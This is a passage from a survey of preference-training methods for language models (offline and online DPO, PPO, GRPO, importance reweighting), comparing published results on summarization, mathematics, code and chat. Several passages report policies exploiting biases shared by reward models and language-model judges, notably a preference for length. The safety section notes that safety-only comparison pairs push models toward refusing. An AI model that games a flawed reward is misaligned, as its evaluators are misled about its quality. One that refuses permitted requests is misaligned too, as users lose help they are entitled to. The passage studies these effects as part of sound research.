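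They then prove that if the policy can represent the best response distribution for every simple reward, the two-stage method ends at a policy that is optimal for some simple reward and, of all such policies, best fits the comparisons. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the stored pairs but are not optimal for any simple reward.

A smaller search needs fewer labels. Zhang gives a bound for an idealized case, in which a learner picks the best-fitting preference function from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error after $n$ comparisons is at most

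$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner needs about 1.8 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee when the set grows from a million functions to a trillion. Training a real network doesn't select from a finite list of functions, so the formula only illustrates the direction of the effect.

These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality. Favoring simple rewards adds an assumption about the task, and a correct assumption can substitute for data. The assumption can hurt if people's preferences are too complicated for the reward model. This happens in Shi and colleagues' cases where a limited reward model made the two-stage method worse than DPO.

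### Summarization with the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation with Pythia models on TL;DR. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the results are averages over three training runs. Their "online DPO" is one round of what we call iterative DPO. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries once from the model they were about to train, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst.

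| Training after supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| DPO on new samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new samples from that policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the smaller model, the setup in the last row scores 7.1 points higher than two passes of offline DPO with the same number of updates. The reward model could still improve a policy that had already trained on every comparison the reward model had seen.

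One rival explanation is that extra examples make optimization easier even when they add no information. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts used for new samples. The win rate rose by only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one, so the number of examples probably wasn't the cause.

They also tested whether reward models cope better with varied data. The TL;DR comparisons contain summaries from many different policies, so they built a narrower dataset in which the 1.4-billion-parameter fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. On this dataset, offline DPO reached 56.8%, DPO on new samples from the fine-tuned model reached 58.8%, and a further round after offline DPO reached 65.2%. Both of the latter still beat offline DPO, which counts against the idea that reward models have an advantage only when the data are varied.

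But these figures also suggest that the source of the responses matters more than it does in the paper's explanation. On the original data, replacing the stored summaries with the starting model's own raised the win rate by 6.4 points. On the narrower data, where the starting model had written both sets, new samples labelled by the reward model added only 2.0 points. Much of the first-round gain in the main experiment may therefore come from removing the initial shift. The comparison is loose because the labels changed from human ones to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o also graded the results.

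The later gain from 56.8% to 65.2% is harder to attribute. That round used fresh responses from the improved policy, labels from the reward model, and additional training, and the team did not separate their effects on this dataset.

### How well each model learns preferences

Researchers can also test the explanation on the reward models themselves, without training another policy. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a DPO policy's implied reward, and an intermediate version that sums token log-probabilities but leaves out the reference policy. They measured the likelihood each assigned to held-out human choices, where guessing scores 0.5.

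| Type of reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Sum of token log-probabilities | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implied reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The models ranked in the same order when each picked the best of up to 25 summaries, a procedure called best-of-N. Zhang found that the separate reward model had a similar advantage at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses.

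Scoring token by token lowered the likelihood by 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.012 for the larger one, as the generation-verification argument predicts. Adding the reference policy lowered it more, by 0.041 and 0.053 respectively. Shi and colleagues' theory offers a reason, since a DPO policy has to learn a mixture of the reward and the reference policy's behaviour. The difficulty of generating responses may therefore explain only part of DPO's disadvantage.

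Random labels also seem to affect reward-model and DPO training differently. Zhang assigned the winner of each training pair by coin flip and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for three epochs. When the model was trained as an ordinary reward model, its loss stayed close to the level expected from guessing. When it was trained with the DPO loss, it memorized nearly all the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose.

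The two versions use the same network up to the output layer. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response, while the language model's has about 103 million and produces a probability for every possible token at every position. This gives DPO many more ways to fit an individual pair without learning a general preference. The test doesn't rule out that a reward model can memorize labels, since the rest of the network is large and a longer training run might succeed.

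Swamy and colleagues also varied the reward model's size. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, much smaller reward models picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models gave no noticeable improvement. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries. These results support the claim that judging summaries takes a simpler model than writing them, at least at the quality these policies reached.

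### Removing the generation-verification gap

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create that condition in two ways, both with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment made writing easier by using two-word summaries, which require little planning by the policy. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs and supplied the reference summaries for the evaluation. Offline DPO had a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round with fresh responses and the reward model raised it only to 23.2%. On full summaries, the same procedure had added 9.6 points.

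The other test made summaries harder to judge. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. The team used this score to label pairs and evaluate policies, but the reward model was not given the reference. To predict the score exactly, it would have to have learned the reference for each post, and a policy that had learned the same references could output them. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and the further online round 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

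Both results match the prediction, although each has another plausible explanation. The 25 two-word summaries came from low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable wording, so many were probably identical or nearly so, leaving the reward model little to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that can't see the reference may give poor labels, which would stop online training from helping however hard or easy the writing is. Swamy and colleagues could reply that they meant to make the reward hard to learn.

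They present the generation-verification gap as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is fair. The hypothesis also predicts a larger online advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents, but their experiments don't test this.

### When the reward model is wrong

A simple reward model helps only if its simple rule is roughly right. Zhang's noise test shows what happens when it isn't. This table adds DP3O and the separate rounds of iterative DPO to the win rates given earlier:

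| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

Even the labels in the first row were noisy. The simulated judge chose between responses according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, and roughly 30% of the time it picked the one with the lower true reward. Flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces the share that favour the better response from about 70% to about 58%. Flipping 45%, as in the last row, reduces it to about 52%, which leaves almost no signal to train on.

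Offline DPO barely improved on the starting model under those conditions, winning 52.1% of comparisons with it. Random errors partly cancel out there, but if chance patterns in the labels lead a reward model to favour evasive answers, for example, it will favour them in every later comparison.

Choosing the best and worst of eight responses then strengthens the mistake. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of eight differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average. If the reward model's scores have a correlation of −0.3 with the true reward, the true reward of the "chosen" response is on average 0.85 standard deviations lower than that of the "rejected" one, and DPO trains the policy to write more like the chosen response.

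The next round starts from this worse policy, so all eight candidates are more likely to share the fault, and the same reward model picks the one that shows it most strongly as the winner. The policy's responses also become less like the stored ones, which leaves the reward model with even less relevant data for scoring them. Nothing in the procedure reveals the error, because the true judge never evaluates the new responses.

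In Zhang's experiment, however, most of the damage came in the first round. With 45% of the labels flipped, average true reward was 1.21 below the starting model's after one round, 1.51 below after two and 1.50 below after three.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward model was still accurate enough for every round of iterative DPO to help. But DP3O beat iterative DPO by 5.2 points without any fresh responses. DP3O's training target keeps the reward model's uncertainty about close pairs, which iterative DPO discards. With moderately unreliable labels, preserving that uncertainty helped more than sampling new responses.

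### Reweighting stored pairs

A developer can also try to approximate fresh sampling without a reward model by giving more weight to stored pairs that the current policy is likely to generate. With exact weights and enough data, this importance weighting gives the same average loss as sampling from the current policy.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derived a variant from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling pairs from the current policy forever and keeping only those that match a stored pair, which already has a label. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to

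$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

One can therefore skip the sampling and multiply each pair's DPO loss by this product. For long responses the product is close to zero, so the method uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. It also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point, $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$. If four tokens are equally likely, each then gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.25, because each is a typical choice. If the probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the last token gets a weight of about 0.01.

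On AlpacaEval 2, the method improved the length-controlled win rate with both stored data and a hybrid set that included fresh responses.

| Model | Stored, DPO | Stored, WPO | Hybrid, DPO | Hybrid, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.2% | 33.8% | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Reweighting the stored pairs closed 22% of the gap to hybrid DPO for Mistral and 35% for Llama. The hybrid recipe follows Rosset and colleagues, whose data also included responses from a stronger teacher model, so fresh responses may not account for the whole gap. Reweighting still helped in the hybrid setting, perhaps because some responses came from other sources and the policy had moved away from the rest during training.

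WPO's weights leave out how likely each response was under the model that wrote it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the weights are exact only if that model gave every response the same probability. Suppose the current policy is equally likely to write two responses, but the original model wrote one of them ten times as often. Fresh samples would contain both equally often, but WPO gives every stored copy the same weight, so the more common response counts ten times as much. Dividing by the original model's probability fixes this, but developers often can't do so for public datasets, whose responses come from many models.

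*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* includes that division. Besides the gains over DPO already described, it reports results for models trained on UltraFeedback, where importance weighting reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 6.3% against 5.8% for DPO, and an MT-Bench score of 5.44 against 5.39. The chi-squared penalty, which needs no importance weights, did better on AlpacaEval 2, at 6.9%. With weak regularization, the weighted runs stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30, as the weights approached zero. This works like early stopping and is useful, but the policy also stops learning at a point where it could have kept improving with fresh responses.

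Ackermann and colleagues apply the weights to the reward model instead. Suppose judges prefer longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a simple reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If most stored answers have 40 to 80 words, the model learns that longer is better, and PPO pushes the policy past 100 words. The data include a few long answers that contradict this rule, but the short ones outnumber them. Weighting each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the policy that generated the data makes the long answers count for more, and a refitted reward model can then learn that shorter is better.

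The method alternates between refitting the reward model in this way and running a stretch of PPO, using the original labels throughout. On TL;DR and a chatbot task, it outperformed ordinary PPO, DPO and WPO. Ordinary PPO also sampled fresh responses, so the improvement over it comes from better use of the old labels. This suggests that a reward model trained only once leaves some of the information in those labels unused.

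The correction makes the result more sensitive to a few pairs. If 1% of 10,000 stored pairs have a weight of 50 and the rest have about 0.5, the weighted average is roughly as noisy as an ordinary average over 400 pairs. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so the correction becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, which is when it is most needed. Developers can cap or flatten the weights to reduce the noise, but this makes the correction less accurate.

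Reweighting also can't supply a missing response, such as C in the earlier three-response example. If a policy samples C, a reward model can score it, but that score is a guess based on what the model learned from A and B.

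## Direct comparisons of DPO, online DPO and PPO

Training DPO on fresh responses closes most of the gap between DPO and PPO, and on some tasks all of it. In the best-controlled comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched a close relative of PPO on mathematics and on open-ended requests. The main exception is an older experiment on competitive programming, in which iterative DPO did far worse than PPO. None of the studies below compares fully online DPO with PPO itself when both are trained against the same reward model, so this conclusion also depends on how closely that relative's results match PPO's.

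Three of the four main studies date from 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and code. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models with DPO and PPO on the same preference data and then varied the reward model. Guo and colleagues asked people to compare the outputs of online DPO with those of offline DPO and RLHF.

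| Study and model | Test | Offline DPO | Iterative or semi-online DPO | Online DPO | PPO or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.611 | 0.678 | – | 0.718 |
| Same | Share of safe responses | 71.8% | 99.9% | – | 99.6% |
| Same | Helpfulness score in the safety test | −1.62 | −2.96 | – | 4.47 |
| Xu and colleagues, Code Llama 34B | APPS, introductory problems | – | 34.2% | – | 44.4% |
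| Same | CodeContests | 0.0% | 3.2% | – | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 13B | Benchmark average over five datasets | 57.7 | – | – | 58.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, PaLM 2-XS | Summaries that people liked best of four | 7% | – | 58% | 6% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 53.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| Same | NuminaMath | 36.4% | 39.3% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Same | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | 39.4% | 61.1% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
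| Same | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | 38.2 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

The last column shows PPO for Xu and Ivison, RLHF for Guo, and GRPO for Lanchantin. The semi-online figures use a synchronization interval of 100 updates in mathematics and 10 on the two open-ended benchmarks.

### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and scored the results with a reward model they had not used in training. By that score, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. Iterative DPO and PPO differed even less in head-to-head comparisons. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36 times and iterative DPO 28 times, with 36 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a third of the time. Human raters favoured PPO by 38% to 33%.

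In the safety experiment, which used the SafeRLHF comparisons, the team marked the more helpful response as chosen when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Offline DPO did badly, even after extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses. Iterative DPO produced safe responses 86.7% of the time after one round and 99.9% after three. The final rate matched PPO's, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

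Some of that helpfulness gap may come from the choice of pairs. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, PPO's helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 5.88. When they also removed the pairs with two safe responses, it fell to −8.04. The remaining pairs rewarded only safety, and refusing to answer is always safe. This swing is nearly twice the gap between PPO and iterative DPO in the table above. In the paper's main safety table, the DPO figures match the run on the filtered pairs, and the PPO figures match the run on all pairs.

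### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five preference datasets of up to 60,908 pairs each, starting from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same pairs, and PPO sampled responses to the same prompts. The comparison reproduces the same-data puzzle with an ordinary chat model.

PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

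The difference between PPO and DPO was larger on some skills than on average. PPO was better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. It also scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, mostly because of one dataset, and PPO-trained models wrote out their reasoning steps more often. The reported safety gain of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 12.1 points higher. On the other four datasets, the safety difference was less than a point either way. PPO was worse at truthfulness on four of the five datasets.

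Better reward models did little to widen PPO's lead. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 53.0% to 58.0%, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of preference data raised that model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

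PPO can also use unlabelled prompts. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before preference training. Iterative or online DPO with a reward model could use the same prompts, so this is an advantage of online training in general. Ivison and colleagues tested neither method, so their results can't show whether PPO's lead comes from its loss or from the new responses it generates during training.

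### Human raters and online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. In the online runs, the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better of two new responses to each prompt throughout training. Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO by 64% to 8% on TL;DR summaries, 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness, with ties making up the rest. The exact percentages are consistent with samples of only 91, 99 and 78 comparisons, but margins this wide are very unlikely to be chance. Online versions of IPO and of SLiC, another loss for preference pairs, beat their offline counterparts by similar or larger margins on summaries.

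When raters chose the best of four summaries, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, far more often than those from offline DPO or RLHF. Offline DPO and RLHF did almost equally well, so there was no gap between them for online data to close.

The comparison between offline and online DPO is hard to interpret because offline DPO learned from stored human comparisons, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L, whose labels may have been more consistent. AI labels alone don't seem to explain online DPO's advantage, since reinforcement learning from AI feedback won only 3% of the four-way comparisons.

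*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes almost all of the improvement from reinforcement learning with AI feedback to the use of a teacher model in the earlier supervised fine-tuning that was weaker than the model giving the feedback. On this view, reinforcement learning partly makes up for poor demonstrations, and a developer might have got much of the gain by starting with better ones.

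A judge's choice between two responses also gives the policy very little information. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead had an AI judge score responses and used the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning. They report better results than both Guo's method and online RLHF, with GPT-4-Turbo as one of the evaluators.

### How GRPO works

GRPO compares each response with others for the same prompt. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this removes the need for PPO's value network and reduces noise in the updates.

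In the version that Lanchantin and colleagues used, the policy writes $N$ responses, and each receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

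GRPO and online DPO are more alike than their formulas suggest. With one correct and one wrong response, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Leaving aside the KL penalty, GRPO then changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that raises a response's log-probability fastest. For the same pair, DPO's update is

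$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two implied rewards. The direction is identical. Only the size of the step differs, because DPO's steps shrink once the policy favours the chosen response by a wide margin.

With larger groups, GRPO also differs from DPO in how much it learns from each problem. In a group of eight responses, GRPO's positive advantages sum to 2 if four are correct, but only to 0.875 if one is. GRPO therefore learns more from problems of medium difficulty, while DPO takes one pair from the problem in both cases.

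### Mathematics with an answer checker

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from the public NuminaMath collection, using a program to check each final answer against a reference answer. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems that didn't have both. In the offline run, the starting model generated all the responses, so there was no distribution shift at the start of training.

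The starting model solved 47.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Offline DPO raised this by 6.3 points, online DPO by 11.3 and GRPO by 10.7. The results for online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of more than a point. The standard errors were calculated from 50 sampled solutions per problem, not from repeated training runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

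The team also tried to make DPO more like GRPO by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one and, in another test, by adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither change made a substantial difference. When both methods used fresh responses and the same checker, the choice of loss hardly seemed to matter.

In mathematics, the offline and online DPO runs also differed in their reference model. The online and semi-online versions regularly replaced it with the latest policy, while the offline version kept it fixed. Without these replacements, online training was more likely to collapse into very short answers with lower rewards. The online advantage in mathematics therefore combines the effects of fresh responses and a moving reference model. Liu and colleagues' earlier result, in which copying the policy's weights into the reference model produced most of the gain on stored pairs,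 suggests that the moving reference model could account for a sizeable part of this advantage.

### Open-ended requests

Every run on open-ended requests kept the reference model fixed, so it can't explain the results there. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. Offline DPO used the same reward model to score responses from the starting model, so the online runs didn't have their common advantage of learning from a reward model's extra training data. Training took 1,500 steps of 32 prompts from a set of 1,000, so it used each prompt about 48 times.

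Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against GRPO, the result depends on who judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, GPT-4o put GRPO ahead by 54.3 to 50.4, while an older version of GPT-4 put online DPO ahead by 60.1 to 55.0. Online DPO led on AlpacaEval 2 with both judges. (Two column headings in the paper's table appear to be swapped. The figures here follow the order that agrees with its other results.)

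### How often the policy must write new responses

In these experiments, a policy trained with a synchronization interval of 100 steps scored as well as a fully online policy, which generated new responses at every step. With 64 mathematics problems in each batch, the first policy trained on 6,400 problems between refreshes of the generating model. Longer intervals also let developers generate many responses in parallel, which saves time when generation is slow.

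Open-ended training tolerated less delay than mathematics training. An interval of 100 updates was unstable with the settings the team used, so they tested 5 and 10. With GPT-4o as the judge, Arena-Hard scores were 50.4 for fully online DPO, 49.8 for an interval of 5 and 43.0 for an interval of 10. With the older GPT-4 as the judge, the scores were almost the same, at 60.1, 60.7 and 59.4. The small prompt set may be one reason for the instability, since 100 updates go through the same 1,000 prompts about three times but cover only a small fraction of the mathematics prompts.

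### What else differs between the methods

*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method for training a policy with a reward model, states that a fair comparison of such methods must use the same reward model, the same prompts and an equal number of generated responses. It adds that a comparison with DPO does not meet this standard, because DPO uses no separate reward model. By these criteria, most of the evidence comes from comparisons in which the methods differ in several ways at once.

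| Comparison | Loss | Responses | Source of the labels | Tuning and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue | Differs | Both fresh, PPO's more often | Learned reward model for both | More changes to PPO's settings |
| Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO and PPO on code | Differs | Both fresh, but DPO also uses stored solutions | Same test cases | PPO makes many more passes |
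| Ivison and colleagues, offline DPO and PPO | Differs | Stored or fresh | Same labelled pairs | PPO also trains a reward model and generates text |
| Guo and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Same | Stored or fresh | People or PaLM 2-L | Online DPO generates and labels text throughout |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Same | From the starting or current policy | Same checker or reward model | Moving reference model in online mathematics only |
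| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO | Differs | Both fresh | Same checker or reward model | GRPO trains on the whole group, DPO on two responses |

Tuning PPO can reverse its ranking against iterative DPO. With a batch size of 64 and standard settings, PPO lowered Code Llama 34B's success rate on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, 16 points below iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues then raised PPO's result to 44.4% by normalizing the advantages, using a larger batch and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. On dialogue, however, PPO scored higher than iterative DPO even without this tuning, at 0.706 against 0.678.

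### Code

APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems with test cases that show whether a program works. In Xu and colleagues' code experiments, every method got its labels or rewards from these tests or from known solutions, so errors in a reward model can't explain why iterative DPO did so much worse than PPO.

On APPS, a problem counted as solved if any of five programs passed the tests. Iterative DPO did slightly or considerably worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes. PPO's advantage grew with model size. It did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters, but at 34 billion it raised the success rate on the hardest problems from 3.9% to 9.1%. On CodeContests, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After offline DPO, it wrote meaningless fragments and solved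 none.

However, iterative DPO had much weaker training data than PPO. For each APPS problem, the team sampled five programs from the base model. If all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which might be nothing like what the model would write. They stopped training DPO after one pass because its performance deteriorated, while PPO trained for 16 passes, with new programs in each.

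The starting model also mattered, and a large initial shift hurt DPO far more than PPO. When a 13-billion-parameter model started from pretraining instead of supervised fine-tuning on similar code, DPO's average success rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%.

The online DPO that matched GRPO in mathematics avoided these weaknesses because it kept generating answers and skipped problems for which none was correct. The same method might close the gap in code, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test it there. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO had a consistent advantage in coding, but they compared it only with offline DPO.

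Newer evidence on structured output is mixed. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), GRPO always produced correctly formatted output, even without a KL penalty, while offline DPO failed when $\beta$ was low. But GRPO received a reward of −1 for every formatting error, while DPO learned only from the two responses in each stored pair. By contrast, in the Roblox search experiment described earlier, GRPO tied with DPO trained on the starting model's outputs when there was a single reward. An offline method may do well enough on a narrow task if its pairs cover the important mistakes.

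### Length and language-model judges

Apart from the mathematics results and Guo and colleagues' human ratings, much of the evidence for online training relies on language-model judges, and the gains they report are larger. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23.4 or 29.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the judge, but by 5.0 points on MATH500. Points on the two tests don't measure the same thing, but a language-model judge and a reward model can share biases that a policy can exploit, and an answer checker has far fewer of them.

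Length is the best-known of these biases. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by a length-normalized reward and reported length-corrected win rates. These steps reduce the length bias, but they don't correct for other stylistic features that both the reward model and the judge may score highly.

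A judge's instructions can also make responses shorter. When Guo and colleagues told their judge, PaLM 2-L, to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Quality also fell, but it stayed above that of the starting model. If a developer compares two online methods without keeping the judge's instructions about length the same, differences in the results may come from the judges rather than the methods.

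Results also differ across benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.1 on their broader measure of instruction following. Longer PPO training kept improving AlpacaEval scores but worsened results on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4's ratings matched human ratings only about 60% of the time.

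Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, because changing the judge can move a result by 20 points. Online DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 83.1% with the older GPT-4 as the judge and 62.8% with GPT-4o. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two. It uses different judges for these tests than for its main evaluations, and cautions that scores are comparable only within a table.

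A model can also reach a high win rate while getting worse at other tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO on WildChat prompts alone. It scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, above the 43.5% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, below the larger model's 67.2%. Training on both mathematics problems and WildChat prompts instead produced scores of 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

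## Experiments across starting models and sources of responses

Whether a model learns more from its own responses or from other models' depends largely on how good its own are. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which improved so much with online DPO in the previous section, was already a finished chat model that solved 47% of MATH500 before that training, so a judge comparing two of its answers will often find a good one. If both answers are poor, the judge can only choose the less poor one, and the model may learn more from a stored pair of responses from stronger models. Experiments with weaker starting models mostly show this pattern, but they cover few models, and some changed the quality of the responses along with their source.

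### Where the best responses lie

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues built small tasks in which they could control how likely the starting policy was to produce the best responses. In the simplest task, each response had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of its tokens' known rewards. One version gave the highest rewards to tokens the starting policy rarely used, and the other gave them to tokens it already used often.

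The team trained policies by sampling several responses, keeping the best and fine-tuning on it. With the same total amount of data, policies learned faster when the samples came from a more recent version of the policy. Samples from older versions did much less harm when the best tokens were already common.

For example, suppose the best response has a probability of 1%, and training copies the best of four samples exactly. Its probability then rises to 3.9%, the chance that it appears at least once among four samples. Training on more sets of four from the starting policy would leave it at 3.9%. Sampling from the improved policy in each new round instead raises it to 15%, then 47%, then 92%. If the starting policy had given the best response a probability of 50%, the first round would have raised it to 94%.

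The next experiments used language models and preferences about length. A reward model trained on stored pairs scored the new responses, so the online runs received no new labels from the true judge.

| Task | Preferred response | Stored responses | Effect of fresher samples on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest | Similar to the starting policy's | Shorter responses after fewer updates |
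| Mode Length | Closest to the dataset's average length | Similar to the starting policy's | Little difference |
| Skew Length | The shortest | 95% cut short, 5% from the starting policy | Shorter responses, with a larger advantage in learning speed |

The last task is the most surprising, because fresh sampling still helped even though most of the stored responses were already short. DPO on fresh responses also beat offline DPO, PPO and supervised methods in the Min Length and Skew Length tasks, while all the methods did about equally well in Mode Length.

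Tajwar and colleagues explain these results with two directions of the KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy. Supervised training on stored responses minimizes a version of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which becomes very large if the policy almost never generates a response that $\pi^*$ generates often. The policy therefore spreads its probability over all the good responses. On-policy training minimizes a version of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which depends on the responses the policy itself generates, so the policy can quickly concentrate its probability on one group of good responses. Pushing down the probability of rejected responses, as DPO does, has a similar effect even with stored data. Accordingly, offline DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the same two tasks.

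The team also argues that real preference data usually resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because judges tend to favour answers much longer than the starting model writes. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and general instructions, fresher samples again produced higher true reward for both methods.

However, length is unusually easy to learn. Some of a policy's responses are always a little shorter than the rest, so the policy can keep improving in small steps. But a weak model that has to write a correct proof may never produce anything better than its usual failures. These tasks show that fresh sampling is more useful when the policy is farther from the best responses, but only if the policy can reach them.

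### Three starting models, two rounds of training

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tests weaker models. Sun, Li and colleagues applied the same DPO recipe to three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, while Zephyr (7 billion parameters, built on Mistral) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only had supervised fine-tuning.

The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which other models wrote four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 scored them. Each pair combined the highest-scoring response with one of the other three, chosen at random. For the on-policy pairs, each model wrote two responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two responses, then labelled both the stored and the on-policy pairs.

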